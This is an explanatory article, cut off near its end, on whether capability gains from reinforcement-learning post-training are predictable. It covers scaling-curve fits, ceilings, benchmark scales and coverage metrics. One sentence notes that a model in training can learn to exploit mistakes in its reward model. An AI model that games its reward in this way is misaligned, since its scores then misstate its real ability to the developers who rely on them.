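# How predictable are capability gains from AI post-training, and do frontier releases show diminishing returns?

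## Post-training and what counts as a diminishing return

Post-training is all the training an AI model receives after pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which it learns to predict text. For years post-training was the cheaper part, and developers used it mainly to shape a model's style and behaviour. Since late 2024 it has also supplied much of the improvement in mathematics, programming and science. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gains now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training.

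The change matters for forecasting AI. Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that pre-training follows curves so regular that developers can estimate a large model's performance before they build it. It is less clear whether post-training is as predictable. People also disagree about whether the gains from one frontier model (one of the most capable in existence when released) to the next are shrinking, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they use "diminishing returns" to mean different things.

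### How developers build a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Controllable AI* (2026), a technical overview, attributes most of a model's general capability to this stage. The result is a base model, which produces fluent text and contains a great deal of knowledge but isn't suited to any particular job.

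Developers next fine-tune the base model on a much smaller collection of requests, each paired with the kind of answer they want, by training it to predict those answers. This mostly brings out abilities the base model already has and sets the format of its answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not use the sample answers. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to favour attempts with higher rewards. In RL from human feedback, the reward represents people's preferences. Nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on a sample of human ratings and use it to score the answers. The reward model makes mistakes, and the model in training can learn to exploit them. A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with an automatic check of whether the final answer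 matches the correct one or the software passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers chose verifiable rewards because noise from a separate reward model could have obscured the learning signal.

According to Wolfe, the most common public recipe for RL has the model try the same problem several times while a program marks each attempt. The update then makes the better-than-average attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. As the model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, so developers have to keep finding harder ones with checkable answers. This is one fairly mundane way that returns to RL could fall.

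The last ingredient is test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. A model can use more of it by writing out longer intermediate reasoning or by making several attempts.

These two uses of compute, for RL and for answering, came together in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. They were the first reasoning models, trained mostly by RL to write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1's performance kept improving both with more RL and with more time spent reasoning. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the accompanying plots showed accuracy rising in a roughly straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. Until then, a developer with more chips would mostly have used them for pre-training, but now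 it could also use them for RL or for longer reasoning.

Leading companies rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to RL, but Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured every stage of training for Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models. Training the larger base model took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Turning it into a reasoning model took a further 97,000, less than a tenth as much, while an ordinary instruction-following version needed only about 7,000. Post-training the reasoning version used 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary one, and 87% of that energy went on generating attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each. After RL, the model scored 8 to 13 points higher on tests of instruction-following and 5 to 6 points higher on tests of complex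 reasoning than it had at the stage just before.

Counting failed runs and experiments changes RL's share of compute. Across the whole Olmo 3 family, RL then accounts for about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of all compute excluding data generation. Any estimate of gain per unit of compute therefore depends on whether it includes failed runs and experiments.

The return on RL also depends on earlier training. Patel and Confavreux (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, write that the best way to divide compute among the stages remains poorly understood. In their simplified mathematical model, the ideal share for RL does not simply rise or fall as the total budget grows. Fine-tuning on examples first shortens the flat stretch at the start of RL, when the model succeeds too rarely to learn much. They also saw this shortening in a small real model. A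 curve that holds for RL on one base model may therefore not hold for another.

### Four questions under one name

Suppose that a model's score on some test rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in training compute. This is a log-linear curve:

score = a + 5 × log₁₀(compute)

where a is the score at one unit of compute. Suppose also that developers use four times as much compute each year. The logarithm of 4 is about 0.6, so the score rises by 5 × 0.6, or 3 points a year. Starting from 40:

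| Year | Compute | Score | Gain in the year | Points per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | | |
| 1 | 4 | 43 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16 | 46 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 64 | 49 | 3 | 0.06 |

Returns are diminishing per unit of compute but not per year. Each added unit of compute yields a quarter of the gain it yielded the year before, and each further point requires about 1.6 times the compute of the previous one (ten to the power of one fifth).

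Pre-training already showed falling returns per unit of compute. Its classic scaling curves are power laws, in which a model's prediction error falls by a fixed proportion each time compute grows by a fixed factor. On linear axes, such a curve drops steeply and then flattens, so Wolfe concludes that improvement becomes exponentially harder with scale. The field still advanced quickly because spending grew exponentially too.

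The yearly gain therefore depends on how fast compute grows. If growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the model in the table would gain 1.5 points a year, and progress would appear to halve although the curve had not changed. Fourfold is realistic, if slightly low. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. On the imaginary curve, that range means between 3 and 3.9 points a year.

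Better training methods also make diminishing returns harder to detect. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year because of better software. On the same curve, a sixfold reduction is equivalent to a gain of 3.9 points a year with no extra compute. Published scores can therefore climb steadily while the return on compute worsens, if better methods make up the difference. Separating the two effects requires experiments that hold the training method fixed and vary only the compute.

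Gain per release is a different matter again, because companies choose when to release. At 3 points a year, a developer with one release a year shows steps of 3 points, and a developer with four shows steps of 0.75. The second looks as if it has stalled. Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's GPT series. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, recounts that researchers at Epoch AI estimated the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found it less impressive. One explanation the researchers offered was that many more notable models had come out in between, so that nobody met the whole improvement at once. (Another was that their data on the older models were thin.)

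Returns can also be measured against spending. Chips get cheaper for the same amount of work, so costs rise more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's figures are 3.5-fold a year for costs and fivefold for compute. On the imaginary curve, a tenfold increase in compute still adds 5 points, but a tenfold increase in spending adds about 6.4. The sums are still large. A November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. For customers, the relevant measure is the price of a given level of capability, which can fall quickly even in a year when the frontier hardly moves.

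### The choice of scale

The calculations above assume that every percentage point represents the same amount of progress. Consider three successive models that score 50%, 75% and 87.5% on the same test. In percentage points, the gains fall from 25 to 12.5, so returns are diminishing. In relative error reduction, progress is steady, because each model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. In odds of success to failure, which go from 1 to 3 to 7, the gains grow from 2 to 4.

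The more useful description depends on what people want from the model. Suppose a job takes ten steps and fails if any step fails, and the score is the chance of getting a single step right. The first model completes the job about 0.1% of the time, the second about 6% and the third about 26%. The smaller improvement in score therefore raises the completion rate by more than three times as much as the larger one. For other purposes the early gains matter most. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where nearly all the value may lie in removing the last fraction of a percent of errors, with scientific discovery, where any success rate above zero could be transformative.

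Percentage scores also have a maximum. A model at 95% cannot gain 10 points however much it improves, and if some of the test's answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model would score below 100%. Researchers call a test saturated once the best models score near its maximum. Slowing scores on a nearly saturated test are not evidence that AI progress is slowing. The log-linear curve above cannot hold indefinitely, because it would eventually pass 100%, and researchers who fit curves to RL runs often use an S-shaped one with a ceiling. The bottom of the scale has a similar problem, because a model that scores zero usually has some relevant ability.

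Between the two ends of a benchmark's scale, the spacing of scores depends on which questions the designers chose. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, where a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 newly solved problems. From the score alone, a reader can't tell whether the model's mathematical ability really accelerated or the model gained one skill that 60 similar problems required.

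### Lewis's argument that capability has no ruler

Lewis generalizes this worry in an essay published in August 2026. To say that a release was a small step, or that progress is exponential, one needs an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale.

The argument depends on how closely a score tracks what the test measures, and how closely that tracks what people care about. Rankings hold even if both links are loose. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better. For the size of a gap to carry over, both links have to be almost as tight as laws of nature. Sprinting comes close, because a time over 100 metres is nearly what people mean by speed. But football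 has no unit of ability in which to express how much better Zinedine Zidane was than an average professional, even though a player's sprint can be timed exactly.

Lewis finds the same gap in every popular measure of AI. Elo ratings, which come from chess, give a true scale of winning odds, and they work for games because being good at a game more or less means winning. But a model that beats another on 99.9% of coding problems is not a thousand times better at coding. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise with capability along an S-curve of the same basic shape. The distances between models depend heavily on that assumption. Lewis concedes that swapping one standard curve for another would change little, but he questions whether chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks share a curve at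 all.

Lewis argues that capability is not proportional to time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Horizon looks like a more promising measure because its units are minutes of human work. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so if capability were proportional to horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows explosively as a task gets harder for them, so each doubling of the horizon may be just one more equal step in capability. The ECI, which rises roughly linearly, and the time horizon, which rises exponentially, would then show the same progress on different scales.

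Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. He also suspects that a change in benchmarks may have produced some or all of this apparent acceleration. Researchers released many new benchmarks around the same time, heavy on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. By his rough calculation, the newer benchmarks separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. He calls the case far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the same data.

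Lewis advises relying on narrower and more concrete indicators, above all economic ones. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, though it may not show how much more capable the new model is.

### What a fixed scale can still do

Lewis rejects Epoch AI's claim that its index is linear, meaning that a 10-point increase should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. But Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not be linear in the index, so part of the dispute is smaller than it looks. For example, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. One commenter on the essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, pointed out that even temperature rests partly on convention, because thermometers built on different physical principles agree only at the points where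 their makers force them to. Engineers manage with a model that predicts the outcome they need, and they keep checking it.

The best reply to Lewis builds on that point, because many useful claims do not depend on equal steps. Rescaling the axis in a way that keeps the order of the scores does not change the date on which the first model passes a given score, or the lag between two developers reaching the same score. It also does not change the compute or money needed to match last year's best model, because that calculation only compares equal scores. Vaintrob, who is as sceptical of benchmark curves as Lewis, accepts rankings, milestones and lags as legitimate uses.

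Vaintrob does not accept extending trend lines, and theme­thod does have a real problem. A straight line on one scale can be a curve on another, so two forecasters with the same data can make different predictions. But they can each write down the score they expect by a certain date and later compare it with the actual score. If straight lines on one scale keep predicting later models' scores well, that is a good reason to forecast with that scale, whether or not its units correspond to anything deeper.

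This also lets us define "diminishing returns" in a way that evidence can test, as later models scoring below the trend that fitted earlier ones. If the trend predicted 80 and the new model scores 74, the model is below the trend on any rescaling that preserves the order of scores. The test requires a fixed scale, but real scales shift slightly. Epoch AI refits its whole index whenever new results come in, which can change even old models' scores. The test also requires a benchmark that isn't saturated, because on a saturated one, a model that has kept to the trend and one that has fallen below it can get the same score.

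## Training experiments: how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute

In a controlled training run, researchers keep the method fixed and measure the model's score as RL compute grows. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of this kind. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, was done largely at Meta, and was presented at ICLR 2026. The researchers found that they could predict the later part of a run from the early part, provided training was stable. This is an advance, although the forecasts were easier to make than they look.

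### The ScaleRL experiments

The main model had 8 billion weights. Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of written-out reasoning, then applied RL using a set of about 53,000 maths problems whose answers software can check. They kept 1,000 of these problems, chosen at random, out of training. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 problems 16 times, and its score was the share of correct attempts. They also trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

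The researchers worked in stages because long runs are expensive. They first compared individual design choices, such as how to turn rewards into weight updates, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-weight model for 100,000 GPU-hours.

To each run they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

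R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R is the score after RL compute C, and R₀ is the score before RL starts. A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

B is easier to interpret after some rearranging:

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

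The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. Doubling the compute doubles this ratio if B is 1 and quadruples it if B is 2. In the long maths runs, B ranged from 1.65 to 2.44.

Past its midpoint, a sigmoid shows stronger diminishing returns than a log-linear curve, because each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the last instead of the same number.

### Why a run can hide its ceiling

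In a hypothetical run with R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours, Cmid/C is 4 after 1,000 GPU-hours, so the model has made one fifth of its possible gain of 0.30 and scores 0.36. After 4,000 hours it has made half the gain and scores 0.45. After 16,000 it scores 0.54.

These three scores lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising by 0.09 with each fourfold increase. Extending the line would give a predicted score of 0.63 at 64,000 hours, but the true score would be 0.58, and further training would never raise it above 0.60.

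Fitting a sigmoid instead of a line doesn't necessarily help. A sigmoid that also starts at 0.30 but has a ceiling of 0.70 (with B = 0.77 and Cmid = 8,850) comes within one percentage point of all three early scores:

| GPU-hours | True curve, ceiling 0.60 | Straight line | Sigmoid, ceiling 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
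| 64,000 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

If the measurements can be off by a point, we can't tell from the first three rows which curve is right. Data from the middle of the range can therefore support a decent short-range forecast but give very little information about the ceiling.

Real runs have the same problem. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sigmoid and a log-linear curve both fitted the observed training well. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), only the smallest models' runs had enough data to determine the sigmoid. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses the same formula and treats fitted ceilings as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceilings.

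### The forecast to 100,000 GPU-hours

For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then kept training to 100,000 to check the fit. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early scores often stray from the curve. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the later scores followed it closely and levelled off near 0.65. For Scout, they fitted the curve to scores up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it up to 45,000, and the match was again close.

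The estimated ceiling depended on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual form for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 1.0, or every problem solved, when fitted to the same scores from the longest run. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500 lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but left the sigmoid's at 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data alone, such as the scores between 30,000 and 60,000 hours. This makes sense because the two formulas become almost identical near the ceiling.

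A forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate, because the model had made most of its gain before the forecast period began. With the fitted values for this run (Cmid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the formula gives about 93% of the total gain by 50,000 hours and about 98% by 100,000. The stretch that Khatri and colleagues forecast therefore contained less than 5% of the gain, which is at most 3 percentage points on the held-out problems. For comparison, they adopted an error margin of 2 points based on how much the fitted ceilings varied when they repeated a smaller run three times.

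The sigmoid correctly predicted the slowdown. On the fitted curve, the doubling from 25,000 to 50,000 hours brought about 13% of the total gain, and a straight line would have predicted about the same from the next doubling. But the other forecasts also started late on the curve, at about 90% of the gain for both Scout and the standard recipe's 16,000-hour runs. A harder test would fit the curve only up to near its midpoint and predict the upper half.

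### What moved the ceiling

Two design choices raised the ceiling substantially in the shorter experiments. One was the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight updates. A common version, DAPO, stops learning from a token once its probability has changed by more than a set amount. Wolfe explains that this can hurt because the dropped tokens include rare but important ones such as "wait", which a model uses when it starts to reconsider its reasoning. A newer loss function, CISPO, limits the influence of such tokens but keeps learning from them, and it reached a clearly higher ceiling.

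The second choice was numerical precision. In these experiments, some chips generated the model's attempts while others updated its weights. The two groups ran different software and so calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer reduced the mismatch, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This gain would be hard to predict from any general theory of RL.

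Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. For example, if chips keep generating attempts while the weights update, they spend less time idle, so the same number of GPU-hours yields more training. However, an appendix to the study counts this choice among those that also shift the ceiling. How a recipe averages and normalises the learning signal also mostly affected efficiency.

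Khatri and colleagues then took the complete ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, running each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all versions now reached the same ceiling, within the error margin. Going back to DAPO barely changed the ceiling but reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model, although it still helped Scout. So a choice that adds nine points to one recipe may add almost nothing to another. A fitted ceiling applies to a particular combination of model, data and recipe, and does not show the most that RL could get out of the model.

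In their conference slides, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. But the recipe with the higher ceiling often looks worse at first, as the fitted values for four of their long runs show. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling | Share of total gain made by 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 97% |
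| Longer attempts allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 66% |
| Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 90% |

In the first two rows, the standard run limited each attempt to about 14,000 tokens, and the other allowed about 32,000. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 70% of its gain and the longer-attempt run only 12%, so a researcher who compared them then would have discarded the better one. On the fitted curves, the longer-attempt run takes the lead only after tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Fitting a ceiling to each run guards against this mistake in principle, but the ceiling is hardest to estimate when a run has made as little as 12% of its gain.

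The smooth, predictable curves come only from recipes whose training stayed stable. Some others broke down before they produced a usable long curve. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on the one published by the Chinese company DeepSeek lasted about 6,000. The usual warning sign was that 10 to 15% of the model's attempts hit the length limit before finishing. A developer trying a new recipe doesn't know in advance whether it will stay stable.

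### How these fits differ from pre-training laws

Both kinds of fit are called scaling laws, but they are made differently. For a pre-training law, researchers train many models of different sizes, measure the prediction error of each, and use the pattern to predict the error of a model that nobody has trained. According to Wolfe, the early work covered eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the later Chinchilla study trained more than 400 models. Each ScaleRL fit instead uses repeated measurements from a single run to predict how that run will continue. Compute grew by a factor of about 67, less than two orders of magnitude, from the start of the fit to the end of the longest run.

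Developers use pre-training laws to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *How to scale RL* (2025), RL fits are more useful for deciding which training method to use for a much longer run. These fits help developers get the most from a base model they already have.

These fits are of limited use for predicting future releases because each keeps the base model and training problems the same, whereas a developer may change the base model, the problems and the recipe between releases. Interconnects points out that the study gives no information about the effect of different training data or how to choose a base model. The fact that one model's score levels off at 0.645 on one set of maths problems doesn't show where its successor's score will level off.

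The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. This is the right way to get a clean curve and is normal in pre-training, but it makes the curve a poor guide to how useful the model is on other tasks. With small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on outside tests stop improving early while the held-out score kept rising. The curve did still fit the scores in a run that mixed maths with programming.

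The study's longest run used about as many GPU-hours as the whole post-training of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. That is large for published research, but when it came out, frontier developers were already increasing their RL compute more than tenfold from one model to the next.

Even with the same model and problems, scores depend on how a developer divides compute as well as on the total. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 GPU-hours and three small open models. They treat compute as the product of problems per update, attempts per problem, and the number of updates. With few attempts per problem, scores rose quickly but levelled off early. With more attempts, scores rose more slowly at first but kept rising for longer, so the best number of attempts grew with the compute budget.

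In one set of experiments, which tested up to 2,048 attempts per problem, going beyond 512 brought no further improvement. Cheng and colleagues argue that a limit is to be expected when the model and the problems stay fixed. The limit varied with the model, the number of problems and their difficulty. Two standard ways of restraining the model's updates helped on easy problems but destabilised training on hard ones. A developer therefore has to find a stable training recipe for its own model and problems before it can use any curve.

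### Larger models gain more from the same increase in compute

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model much more widely. They applied RL to seven models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights, using about 50,000 maths problems. They repeated each configuration three times and tested on 500 held-out problems. Instead of a sigmoid, they fitted a power law to the error rate, the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong:

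log(error rate) = −k × log(C) + E

E sets the starting level of the curve. The slope k measures how much a model benefits from more compute, and it depends on the number of weights N:

k = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N)

In one of the fits to the base models, Kmax was 0.135 and N₀ was 13.1 billion. With those values, a tenfold increase in RL compute removes about 10% of the errors of a model with 7 billion weights, 20% for one with 32 billion and 23% for one with 72 billion. The reduction would never exceed 27%, however large the model.

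Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models learn more efficiently, but that the advantage of size starts to shrink beyond 32 billion weights. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests on a single larger model. The formula for k also has a built-in limit, so any fit would produce one. Fitting only the models up to 32 billion weights gave a Kmax of 0.152, which would raise the limit from 27% to about 30%.

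They used that second fit to predict the slope for the 72-billion-weight model, and the prediction was close. This goes further than ScaleRL because it uses some models to predict another, as pre-training laws do. The same formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, but with noticeably smaller slopes, so a developer with a new kind of model would have to measure its slope separately.

This power law most likely describes the steep middle of an S-shaped curve, as the straight line did in the invented example, which would reconcile it with the ScaleRL results. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the same data and find that it also works well. They show that the slope k on such a curve is greatest in the middle and shrinks towards zero at both ends. The power law is therefore a good approximation in the middle, but it doesn't justify expecting errors to keep falling at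 the same rate. A power law in the error rate has no ceiling short of a perfect score, and fitting one to the 100,000-hour run gave the impossible ceiling of 1.0.

Developers may be able to delay running out of suitable problems by reusing them. Tan and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of training, using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance compared with using fresh problems. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit, learning the particular training problems at the expense of its performance on new ones.

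### A game in which the trend breaks down

Maths problems with one checkable answer are a fairly tidy setting for RL. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar regularities in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Its agents were small neural networks that learned to play from scratch, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

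The average game score was a poor basis for forecasts, and in Craftax it didn't follow a straight line against log compute. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared agents in pairs on the same game levels, counted the agent with the higher score as the winner, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. Elo rose by about 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The same agents' progress looked much more predictable in Elo than in average score, which supports choosing a scale by how well it forecasts.

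They fitted the Elo line over a hundredfold range of compute and extended it. The predicted win rates in each game were off by about 6 percentage points at ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and by about 11 points at a hundred times. Both agents in the hundredfold test finished about 80 Elo points below the line, which is roughly a third of the gain expected from a tenfold increase in compute. Two runs are too few to show that the line was starting to bend, but they show that errors can grow as forecasts extend further beyond the fitted range. The forecasts were still accurate enough to plan with. The larger Craftax agent set a new record for the game, scoring 54.0% of the maximum against a previous best of 20.6%.

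In Craftax, this overall trend temporarily reversed. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations of training, lost to it at three times that amount, and was ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues therefore conclude that no single log-linear law describes the best results throughout training. They suspect that the game's design caused the reversal. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which is easy and earns rewards. Later they discover how to enter the dungeon, which earns more, and they stop fighting on the first level because they don't need to. Swapping one skill for another requires no extra capacity, so the smaller network has the advantage because it can play more of the game for the same compute.

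The agents' achievement records fit this explanation, because success at entering the dungeon rose as success at fighting fell. Zheng and colleagues argue from this that scaling laws need not exist for every RL environment. In Craftax, the long-range trend was a reasonable guide across several orders of magnitude of compute, but a developer who chose between the two networks based on results at 10¹⁴ operations would have picked the wrong one for a run three times as long.

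## Training experiments: what sets the ceiling and whether gains carry over

Each ScaleRL forecast kept the base model and training data fixed and covered problems of the same kind. Experiments published in 2026 varied the tests, the base model and the data, so they give a better idea of why training curves flatten.

### Forecasts outside the training domain

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used RL to train two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 maths problems. They trained a second copy of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear curve to each Qwen run's scores up to step 200. Then they continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute, and compared both curves with the new scores.

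The curves separated only after step 200. The maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The run with added programming problems flattened, so the sigmoid tracked it better on most tests, and the log-linear curve over-predicted its scores by a growing margin. The two runs shared a base model, a recipe and nine tenths of their problems, yet a different curve suited each. This difference was hard to predict from how well the curves fit the scores up to step 200.

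The forecasts worked well for maths tests and for the average of all five tests. They were less reliable for programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that any particular skill is predictable.

The fitted ceilings were even less reliable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the run that included programming problems scored 36.7% at step 200. Its fitted ceiling was about 12 points higher (48.5%) if the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours, but only about one point higher (38.0%) if they counted training steps.

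The researchers also tested how far the benefits of maths training spread. These are some of the scores (in percent) before and after 200 steps of maths-only RL:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
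| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models improved at maths, but on planning and tool use one improved and the other got worse, even though they trained on the same problems. Gemma may have gained less because its developer had already post-trained it.

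Some of the losses have fairly simple causes. On one tool-use question, the Qwen base model made the single correct call, but after RL it failed because it made the same call, then invented further interaction and repeated the call. The choice of training problems also had effects that would have been hard to predict. Adding the 5,000 programming problems raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 33.1% to 46.2%, a bigger difference than on any of the programming tests.

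### What pre-training contributes

Varying the base model takes a lot of compute because each one needs its own pre-training run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* made this feasible by using chess. It pre-trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles with one correct solution. In all, it tested 36 combinations of pre-training and RL.

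Most of these RL runs ended long before any plateau, so the researchers described each with a log-linear curve, which they then tied to the base model:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / Cref)

R is the score after RL compute C, and Cref is a fixed reference amount of compute. L is the pre-training loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. The function f converts this loss into the expected score at Cref. The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it depends on the number of weights N and pre-training tokens T.

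Pre-training loss predicted models' scores very well, both early and late in RL. The rank correlation between loss and score had an absolute value of 0.93 after a little RL and 0.99 after a lot, so RL did not erase the differences between base models. Models with more pre-training data also improved faster under RL (the rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the amount of data), while the number of weights mattered less.

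These results imply that the best way to divide compute between pre-training and RL depends on the budget. With a small budget, more pre-training helped more than extra RL, which could not make up for a weak base model. As total compute grew, RL's share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million weights. When the researchers extended their formula to compare model sizes, the best share for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million weights to 28% at 680 million. Patel and Confavreux's simplified model did not show such a steady rise, so the pattern may not be general.

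The researchers found the same two relationships in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, using 14 versions saved during pre-training. They caution that their chess figures are not quantitative predictions for language models. Chess has a tiny vocabulary and answers that can be checked exactly, and frontier models are far larger than the models studied.

If the pattern holds at the frontier, some of the slowdown in pre-training loss would also appear in models after RL. But a better base model would raise the whole RL curve, so a developer whose current run has flattened could start again from a higher level.

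### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, the base model limits what RL can achieve.

The usual evidence is coverage (pass@k), the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

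| Attempts allowed | Coverage before RL | Coverage after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

With one attempt, RL has nearly tripled the score. With 256 attempts, it has halved it.

A rise in coverage can also mislead. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts goes from 23% to almost 100%. The problem looks newly solvable, although the base model could already solve it about once in a thousand attempts.

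In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on maths, programming and visual reasoning, and found the crossover from the table in these real models. The RL versions did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. For example, on the Minerva maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Coverage often fell further as RL continued.

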